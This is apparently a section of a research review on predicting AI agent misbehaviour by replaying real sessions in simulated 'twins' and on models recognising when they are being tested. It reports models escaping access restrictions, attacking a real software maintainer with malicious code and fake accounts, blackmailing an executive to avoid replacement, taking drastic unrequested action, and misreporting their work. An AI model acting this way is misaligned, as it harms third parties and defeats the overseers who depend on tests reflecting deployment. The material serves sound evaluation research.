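OpenAI's researchers made and scored all these forecasts themselves, using traffic that only the company can see. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment on its own chatbot, and Williams and colleagues have asked others to test how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour. The closest outside work is at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, where developers test customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated sessions takes under ten minutes, and that simulations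 have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But Nubank does not use the simulations to forecast failure rates, and it bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

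## Building twins of agent sessions

Replaying a chat takes little more than its text, but agents such as OpenAI's Codex also act on things outside the conversation. They read and edit files, run tests, install software and send requests over the network. They do this through *tool calls*, which are commands that the model writes and other software carries out. The full record of a session, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a *trajectory*. Williams and colleagues note that one trajectory can contain hundreds of tool calls.

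### Where the recording runs out

Each tool call in an agent session can change what later calls return. Suppose the old model fixed a bug and ran the tests, and the recording contains the test output. If the new model starts by renaming a function, the recorded output is wrong because it describes code that the new model no longer has. Such a mismatch can begin with the first command and affect the next two hundred, whereas in a chat it affects perhaps a search or two before the response ends.

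If the team let the new model use the real tools instead, it would be working with systems that have changed since the recording, and an unreleased model could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model was told to post its results only to a company chat channel. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method.

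Testers therefore want tools that return realistic results without taking real actions. One solution is to have a second language model write the results. This idea goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). They used it to look for risky behaviour in invented tasks, so the simulated results did not have to match any real session.

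The simulator in a twin has to produce plausible results and keep track of what the agent has changed. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests this second ability. A model receives the code of a small service, some earlier calls and responses, and a change to the code or stored data, then predicts the responses to the next 40 calls. Across 255 scenarios, the change affects only 2,476 of the 10,200 responses. A simulator that ignored the change could still get about three quarters of the responses right, so Zhang bases the main score on the affected ones.

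### OpenAI's reconstruction of coding sessions

Williams and colleagues tried to build twins of about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, sampled at random from the sessions for which they had the complete code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories. Its successor, GPT-5.5, redid the last turn of each, while a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools using four aids.

The simulator's first resource was the original trajectory. If the new model runs a command that the old one ran, the simulator can return the recorded result. If the command is only similar, the simulator can adapt that result. It can also reproduce a temporary service failure, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The trajectory becomes less useful as the new model departs from it.

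The second was the code as it stood at the time of the session, in a *container*, an isolated environment where commands can run without affecting other systems. The simulator could run any command there that didn't need a network or other outside system, and return the real output. The third was a searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which showed what each tool's responses usually look like. The fourth was read-only access to network services, so the simulator could look things up but not change them.

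A separate study, *MCP-Persona* (2026), supports using recorded tool behaviour. It compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 real traces, after rebuilding the starting data for each trace. Simulators based on documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the service's specific codes and formats. On two measures of text overlap with the real responses, simulators based on observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high as those based on documentation alone.

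To test the reconstruction, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, again based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. The *realism win rate* is how often it picked the simulated one instead, so 50% means the judge did no better than guessing. The rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested helped by itself, and combining them helped more.

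OpenAI also repeated the same-model replay it had used for chat, this time having GPT-5.4 continue its own recorded agent sessions with simulated tools. It describes the resulting misbehaviour rates as matching the real ones "just about, within error bars". In the same simulated environment, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has used versions of this method for two releases. For the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, it ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from the same prefixes and graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases. The GPT-5.6 card, from July, reports that the simulation predicted more level-3 actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and that monitoring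 of real internal use then showed an increase "of similar magnitude". That phrase allows for a fairly large error, but unlike a judge's opinion, the comparison tests the simulation against real use.

### What a realism judge can miss

A judge may be unable to tell real and simulated sessions apart even when the agent behaves differently in them. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real continuations and 3 in 1,000 simulated ones. A judge who knew these rates could label the misbehaving continuation as simulated whenever only one of the two misbehaved. If the judge had no other clue, this strategy would lower the realism win rate only from 50% to 49.9%, although misbehaviour is three times as common in the simulation.

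The reverse can happen too. The judge may spot a date format that the simulator always gets wrong but the agent ignores. The win rate would then be low even though the agent behaved the same way in the real and simulated sessions.

The 49.5% also depends on how Williams and colleagues ran the test. They improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, so a judge not involved in this process might find faults that theirs missed. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge was comparing two models as well as two environments. A difference in how the models write could have exposed the simulation or helped to hide its faults. In the July system card, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the realism win rate was 42%. This lower rate does not show that the simulator had become worse, because the judge may have been better.

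Same-model replay is stronger evidence because it compares the behaviour the team wants to predict, but it is weak for rare events. At a rate of 0.01%, 120,000 trajectories contain about 12 cases. If the simulation produced 24, the difference would be about two standard errors, so even a doubling would be hard to tell from chance.

### People and simulated users on the same tasks

OpenAI's test stops when the agent hands control back to the user. To study a longer session, a team also needs someone to answer the agent, because the recorded user's next message may not fit what the new agent did. For example, the recorded user may have written "undo that commit" when the new agent has not committed anything.

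Most agent tests therefore use a language model as the user, and two studies have compared these simulated users with people. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a user with written instructions asks an agent to change a booking or return an order. A program checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as users, reaching up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people or play roles than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the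 task instructions, not to greater realism.

The general-purpose models played users who were easier to deal with than real people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated users also tended to give all the relevant details at once and to complain less when something went wrong. In a small test on 50 tasks, new instructions meant to correct this made some features of the messages more human, but the average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

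In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulation understated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They tested an agent based on GPT-4o on 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had always failed with a simulated user to tasks it had always completed, so its simulated success rate averaged 50%. Its success rate with people in the United States was 45.2%, about five points lower, but within a level the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

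Some of the difference on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Fresh simulated runs of the hardest tasks would probably have given a success rate above zero. This effect is unlikely to explain the difference on the moderate tasks. The simulated average across all the shopping tasks was 67.8%, so fresh runs would more likely have raised the moderate tasks' 60% simulated success rate than lowered it.

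Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. A developer working from the simulations would spend time on the agent's mistakes and overlook its trouble with people who misunderstand the task or leave something out.

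The size of the gap depended on the user. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. Replacing the model that played the user could also change the success rate by almost nine points.

The participants are only a partial substitute for real users, since they were acting out written instructions and had no order or flight of their own at stake. The automatic score may also not measure what users care about. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants thought 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures were successful. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to coding.

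Two projects have built simulated users from recorded coding sessions. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the recorded user's goals and the conditions under which the user spoke up. After each of the agent's turns, the model either sends a message or stays silent. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead records what the user wanted, what led them to ask for it and what would satisfy them. Its simulated user objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

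Kim and colleagues compared two simulators, SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together, on 89 sessions. The simulators were about equally good at imitating the user's next message in the original recording, with SWE-WhatIf scoring 53.2 out of 100 and SWE-Together 51.3. The researchers then replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the user had objected to and another told to avoid them. The second agent should do better if the simulated user reacts as the real one did. Counting ties as half, it won 66.3% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf but only 55.6% with SWE-Together, and the latter result could be due to chance. In 96.1% of the replays with SWE-Together, the simulated user at some point just accepted the agent's work or told it to continue. A simulator that imitates a user's recorded messages well may therefore still not react properly to a different agent.

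In SWE-WhatIf, 52.2% of replays contained a request for extra work that the real user never made. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) treats such additions as grounds for rejecting a conversation, even if it sounds natural. It also requires repeated runs with an unchanged agent to give much the same results.

### A worked study of a coding agent

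The following study and its numbers are invented for illustration. A company runs its coding agent on model A and wants to know how often model B would do something the user had not authorised, such as deleting files outside the task.

The team draws 12,000 sessions at random from the past four weeks, all from users who have agreed to this use. It can rebuild only 9,000, because the rest depended on live systems that have no copy. Real studies often lose far more. Wu and colleagues ended up with 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, partly because they rejected sessions whose main result depended on things like deployments, private credentials or live services. Those may be the sessions where an agent can do the most harm.

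In each session, the team picks one user message at random as the branching point and removes everything after it. The agent then works until it hands control back to the user, so the study needs no simulated user. Branching later, between two tool calls, would keep the twin closer to the recording, but model B would start from a situation that model A's decisions had created. The team also avoids choosing points just before a known violation by model A, because doing so would make the simulation look too safe.

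Next, the team saves the session's state at the branching point. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changes during a task, gives a suitable list of what to save: the history visible to the agent, its working files, the state of the software that runs the agent, the available tools, the settings and the counters. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) adds the state of running processes, such as open files and random-number generators. Many systems omit some of this. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the files and the transcript but no running processes, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), which replays 50 recorded developer sessions, starts from a saved version of the code rather than the exact files at the branching point.

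Rerunning the recorded commands may not restore the same state, because a command that downloads the latest version of a package may now get a different version. So the team compares the restored files with the saved ones and runs a few fixed commands in each copy to see whether the output matches.

It then runs models A and B from every frozen state, using a tool simulator it had tuned on other sessions. The real half of each pair is what model A did in the recording.

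| Continuations of the same 9,000 sessions | With a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, recorded | 180 | 2.0% |
| Model A, simulated tools | 135 | 1.5% |
| Model B, simulated tools | 270 | 3.0% |

The team puts all three sets in the same format, removes the model names and any traces of the simulator, and has one grader score them in random order. People then check every flagged continuation and a random sample of the others, because graders are least reliable on borderline cases. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.5 rated 97.6% of clear level-3 cases as level 3 or higher, but only 69% of the cases that people had labelled borderline. If more of model B's violations are borderline, the grader will miss more of them.

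The first two rows show the same-model check. Model A broke the rules only in the recording in 125 sessions, only in the simulation in 80, and in both in 55. Its rule-breaking rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the recordings than in the simulations, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the simulation makes model A look safer than it is.

To measure the noise floor, the team has to repeat both the real and the simulated runs. It cannot rerun a real session on live systems, but it can approximate this for 1,000 sessions that used only local tools, by running model A on each one five times with the real tools in a container and five times with simulated tools. If two runs with the same kind of tools disagree almost as often as a real and a simulated run do, most of the 205 mismatched sessions are noise, and only the imbalance between 125 and 80 is evidence of an effect of the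 simulator. RippleCP handles a related problem in its own pairs, where the sign of a single difference can change between runs, by repeating the unstable cases and never discarding them.

The correction for model B uses model A's ratio of real to simulated violations:

3.0% × (2.0% / 1.5%) = 4.0%

Treating the three counts as independent gives a 95% interval from about 3.1% to 5.2%. Adding the 0.5-point gap instead of multiplying would give 3.5%. Multiplying is right if the simulator misses the same share of both models' violations, for example because it rarely reproduces the tool failures that lead to them. Adding is right if the missing violations come from situations where both models misbehave equally often. The team should choose one method before seeing the results and report the other as a check.

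The 4.0% applies only to sessions like the 9,000 that the team could rebuild. In the 3,000 that it could not, model A's recorded rate was 3.0%, which is 1.5 times its rate in the 9,000. If the same ratio holds for model B, its rate in the 3,000 would be 6.0%, and its overall rate would be 0.75 × 4.0% + 0.25 × 6.0% = 4.5%.

Model A's gap can't be used to predict the gap for a kind of violation that only model B commits. Suppose model B searches the computer for passwords when it lacks access to something, which model A never does. The simulator then has to generate the search result. Model B may use a password file if the simulator invents one, but may give up if the search finds nothing. The measured violation rate would therefore depend on which result the simulator generates. The team can check for this by logging whether each tool result was taken from the recording, produced by the container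 or invented by the simulator, and by reading the violations that followed an invented result.

A limited release can test the forecast. If model B handles 5,000 real sessions under close monitoring, a rate of 4.5% would produce about 225 violations. A count of 100 or 400 would show, before most users had the new model, that the correction had failed.

### Consent, privacy and side effects

Permission to use a conversation may not cover everything in a coding session. The code may belong to the user's employer, and the files may include passwords or records about customers who haven't consented. For their ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and published only totals. A team that rebuilds coding sessions has to remove sensitive information from the files and tool results as well as the messages.

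The cleaning has to be consistent. If the team replaces a name in the transcript but not in the matching folder, the agent's commands will fail for a reason that did not exist in the real session. ShutdownMod has the same problem when it moves a project to a new location, so it rewrites the file paths in the recorded messages to match. The simulator could also copy one customer's data from the database of past tool results into the twin of another customer's session. Keeping a separate database for each organisation would prevent that, but would give the simulator fewer examples.

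Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks, since a search query can carry a secret out of the company. The team can have the simulator make all outside requests and block any that contain text from the user's files. The container should have no network connection and only dummy passwords. The container also needs monitoring, because the model that posted its results publicly took an hour to find a weakness in its restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up.

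The recordings may also reveal damage that has already happened. If the graders find that model A deleted a user's work without permission, the company may want to tell that user, but it cannot if it has destroyed every link between the session and the account. It could instead leave the key linking sessions to accounts with a group outside the study, which would contact users when the graders report serious harm.

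## When the model can tell the twin from the real episode

A misplaced tree in a Virtual KITTI clone could hide a car from the tracking software, but the software could not infer from the tree that the scene was simulated. A language model can sometimes make that kind of inference from errors in a simulated twin. If it behaves differently because it recognises the twin as a test, that recognition confounds the comparison with the real episode, and more accurate tool results may not remove the confound.

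*Evaluation awareness* covers several things that researchers have to measure separately. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may mention the possibility unprompted, usually in its chain of thought. It may also change its behaviour, and only this biases a matched pair. The first can be much more common than the second, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a series of simulated hacking challenges that were really tests of alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what people intend it to do. The model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of sessions, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

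### The size of the bias

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *m*₀ when it suspects nothing and at rate *m*₁ when it suspects a test. Let *q* be the share of twins in which it suspects a test, and *p* the share of real episodes in which it does so by mistake. If nothing else differs between the halves, the average gap is

real rate − simulated rate = (*q* − *p*) × (*m*₀ − *m*₁)

The gap is zero if the model is suspicious equally often in the real and simulated episodes, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. So a team that knows only how often a model recognises its tests can't tell how wrong the results are.

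### Three measures on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's responses in real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and traditional tests. To measure whether the model can tell real use from an evaluation when asked, they used a method from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and classified it. Separate monitors searched the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the work.

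| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | At most 14% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | At most 0.05% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | At most 0.3% | 0.84–76.0% |

The limits for replay come from the researchers' statement that all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the traditional tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. It did so mostly from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

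The formula above gives a rough limit on the bias from these figures. In the worst case, GPT-5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 14% of replays and 5.38% of real conversations, the misbehaviour rate in replays would then be about 9% too low, which is small compared with the typical forecast error, a factor of 1.5. On a traditional test that the model recognises 98.9% of the time, the measured rate would be about 99% too low.

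This calculation assumes that suspicion is equally likely in every conversation. But suspicion may be concentrated in the conversations where it distorts the estimate most. For example, a request for help with a violent crime might be both likely to elicit misbehaviour and likely to look like a test. The team should therefore compare suspicion in real and replayed conversations separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

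Recognition also changes from one model to the next, so a correction based on an older model's pairs may not hold for a newer one. In the simulated hacking challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often a model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 10% of sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24% and GPT-6 Astra in 89%. If such suspicions alter behaviour, the gap measured on GPT-5.5 would be of little use for GPT-6 Astra.

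### How the question affects the answer

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test can overstate what it notices on its own, because the question suggests the possibility. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025), an interim report on the work that led to Needham and colleagues' paper, compared 162 ways of asking. The answers depended heavily on the wording, and a question that worked well for one model or kind of task often did poorly for another. Averaged over the questions, ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent sessions.

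A commenter on the report tried similar questions on Anthropic's internal coding traffic. Asked whether a prompt came from a user or a test, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 sampled prompts real in all three attempts. There were far more false alarms when the question presented the asker as an auditor looking for synthetic conversations. An awareness rate therefore means little unless researchers also ask the same question about real transcripts, as in the GPT-5.2 comparison.

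The interim report also identified features that made a scenario seem artificial or real. Multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test in chats, while typing errors made a chat seem real. Placeholder file names such as `foo/bar.py` revealed that agent scenarios were tests. Testers can easily remove such signs, but a capable model may also notice an improbable situation, such as an unguarded password beside a note about the model's imminent shutdown.

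### Making simulated sessions harder to recognise

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make whole simulated sessions more realistic. They used Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the tool results for the model under test, the target. They measured a realism win rate, with the target itself as the judge. In most of the experiments, the target compared an audit with an unrelated real conversation, whereas OpenAI's judge had compared two continuations of the same session.

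The researchers' first technique, *critique refinement*, improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it:

1. The auditor drafts a message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target picks the more realistic version, which goes into the next round.

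In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of critique refinement and then competed in a knockout. Across 149 scenarios, the realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5 and from 14% to 23% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Extra computation alone was not enough to match this method. When the researchers used a similar amount on longer audits of Sonnet 4.6 with many branches and kept the most realistic branch, the win rate was 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

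The same model chose the more realistic drafts and later judged the finished audits. Some of the gain may come from features that this particular model rates as realistic, much as tuning on the Virtual KITTI pairs made their gaps look small. Using a judge from another developer could check this. But the target's own judgement is the relevant one for predicting whether it will recognise the test.

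The second technique changes the *harness*, the program that supplies a coding agent's standing instructions, tools and reminders. Ahlqvist and colleagues' DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) puts the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, and intercepts the traffic so that the auditor still controls what the target sees. On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Three other models gained one or two points, which could be chance. Combining the two techniques gave the highest win rate for every model, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

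These comparisons mix two sources of suspicion, the task and the simulated environment. An audit about sabotaging a competitor looks unlike an ordinary coding session even if every tool result is perfect. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had separated the two by having the auditor recreate a harmless real session. Ahlqvist and colleagues did the same with 50 real Claude Code sessions, starting each simulation from the user's first message and comparing it with the original. The pairs were matched except that different models produced the two halves. Neither technique alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them did not help. The simulated environment was therefore detectable even when the task was real.

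### What the more realistic audits found

Critique refinement also changed which misconduct appeared. The overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

In the original audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach a responsible person. These three conditions did not occur together in the more realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for.

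Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits. When the same kind of harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, it often complied, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it. In long tasks, it also reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals.

These differences cannot be attributed to recognition alone, because the realistic audits were also longer, more gradual and less blunt. They also followed the researchers' scenario less closely. For GPT-5.5, a judge's score for adherence to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the results show that a tester who relies on crude scenarios may find misconduct that rarely occurs in deployment and miss the kind that does occur.

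### Judges that favour the second transcript

The realism win rate also depends on the order in which a judge reads the transcripts. Menon, in a project supervised by Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, compared ten Petri audits with ten real conversations in both orders. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an audit's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when the audit came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

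Using each order equally often does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a judge simply picks the second transcript in a share *b* of comparisons, and in the rest picks the audit as more realistic at a rate *w*. The balanced win rate is then

*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*w*

If *b* is 0.4 and *w* is zero, the measured win rate is 20%, even though the judge identifies every audit when it chooses by content. Position bias pulls the measured rate towards 50%, which makes the simulator look more realistic than it is.

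Menon also had the same judges rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10, and the results differed from those of direct comparison. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. In direct comparisons balanced for order, the win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Menon leaves open which method better reflects evaluation awareness. Separate ratings seem closer to a real test, in which the model sees only its own session. The study used only ten audits and two judges, so the size of the position bias may not carry over to newer models, but randomising the order and reporting the win rate for each position takes little extra work.

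### Changing only the cue

Evaluators can directly test whether recognising a simulation changes what a model does by running the same simulated episode twice and changing only the signs that it is a test. Any systematic difference in behaviour then comes from those signs. Detection rates and win rates don't measure this effect.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) attempted this with 371 short role-playing prompts. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored how much each prompt resembled real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if none scored higher. Six models, all now dated, responded to both the original and the selected prompts, and judges labelled each response honest, deceptive or a refusal.

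| Model | Deceptive, original → rewritten | Honest, original → rewritten | Refusals, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 → 204 | 21 → 83 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 → 204 | 23 → 72 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 205 → 97 | 24 → 141 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 → 147 | 54 → 73 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 342 → 258 | 21 → 50 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 291 → 281 | 49 → 54 | 31 → 36 |

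On average, deception was 25.5 percentage points lower on the less test-like prompts, while honesty was 12.6 points higher and refusals were 12.8 points higher. The models therefore behaved worse on the test-like prompts, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds", though their results suggest the reverse.

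A simpler explanation is that the rewriting changed the task from role-play to advice. A model may play a dishonest character and still advise a user to be honest. One original prompt tells Claude that it is an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager then asks why the project was late. Claude gave an excuse, as the character would. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended honesty.

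The probe scores also make it doubtful that recognition caused the whole change. The share of prompts that the probe classified as real use rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so it still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests. Deception fell more often where the score rose more, but those may be the prompts that the rewriting changed most. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand for changes in meaning, but their examples include rewrites that turned role-play into a request for advice. A better control would turn each scene into a request for advice while keeping the exam-like layout.

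### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK institute started from a real episode. In July 2026, it gave Mythos 5 hacking challenges on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated.

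If that belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this on simulated copies of the session. Long agent sessions exceed the amount of text a model can process, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. In some copies the model then continued the task with simulated tools, and in others the researchers asked it about the situation.

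After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 edits. Only a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a large effect, reducing attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Four other Anthropic and OpenAI models tested the same way, and Mythos 5.1, also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

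This is a better comparison than the one in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, because the task stayed the same and the researchers chose what information each copy contained. But every copy began with the model about to carry out a plan it had already made, so the result may not apply to the decision to make such a plan. The tools were also simulated, and Mythos 5 may have noticed signs of this that contradicted the edits. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often.

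Their work also shows that recognition can push behaviour in opposite directions. A model may attack a target it believes is simulated because it expects no harm, but it may hold back if it believes that someone is testing its alignment. A single measure of evaluation awareness combines these two beliefs, so their effects could cancel out in an average.

### Sorting by what the model says it believes

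Researchers sometimes skip the editing and sort finished runs by what the model said about its situation. Anthropic did this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In the scenario, Claude Opus 4 works as a company's email agent and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

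This is weaker evidence than it looks that recognition suppresses misconduct, because nobody assigned the model's belief in each run. Runs that reach different conclusions about whether the scenario is real may also differ in other ways. Suppose half of 1,000 runs happen to begin with careful reasoning and half with hasty reasoning, and that the model's belief has no effect on whether it commits blackmail.

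| Kind of run | Concludes "test" | Concludes "real" | Blackmail rate, whatever the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 careful runs | 400 | 100 | 10% |
| 500 hasty runs | 100 | 400 | 60% |

Of the runs that conclude "test", 20% end in blackmail (40 careful runs and 60 hasty ones). Of the runs that conclude "real", 50% do (10 careful and 240 hasty). Sorting the runs by belief therefore produces a 30-point difference, all of which comes from how carefully the model reasoned.

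The model's stated belief can also result from its plan. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. Sorting such runs by stated belief could make an excuse for the attack look like its cause.

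A team can avoid these problems by adding a sign of testing to randomly chosen twins. In an invented example, adding a folder called `eval_run` raises the share of twins in which an agent suspects a test from 14% to 64%, and the violation rate falls from 3.0% to 2.0%. If a 50-point increase in suspicion lowers the violation rate by one point, an increase from 0% to 100% would lower it by about two. If the agent also suspects a test in 5% of real sessions, suspicion is nine points more common in the twins without the folder than in real sessions, so those twins understate the violation rate by about 0.18 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the folder affects behaviour only by raising suspicion, and that suspicion has the same effect in every session. An 80% chance of detecting the one-point drop would require about 3,800 sessions with the folder and as many without it.

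### How much recognition matters

Recognition undermines a test most when the model passes it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test. The UK institute has a similar problem with its newer results. In its 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of sessions, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real.

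There is also some experimental evidence that recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who altered a model's internal activity to weaken its response to signs of testing and found that its outputs became more like its outputs in deployment. The researchers controlled the internal state, so the objection to sorting by stated belief does not apply.

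However, a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in deployment. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the mathematics and coding tests as evaluations, but never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning on them. Ahlqvist and colleagues judge that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. They recommend longer audits over more realistic ones for testers who mainly want to find as much misconduct as possible. Sheahan and Carroll also found that rankings from Petri's recognisable audits closely matched those from replayed public chats. This fits the same view, although similar rankings are little evidence of similar levels.

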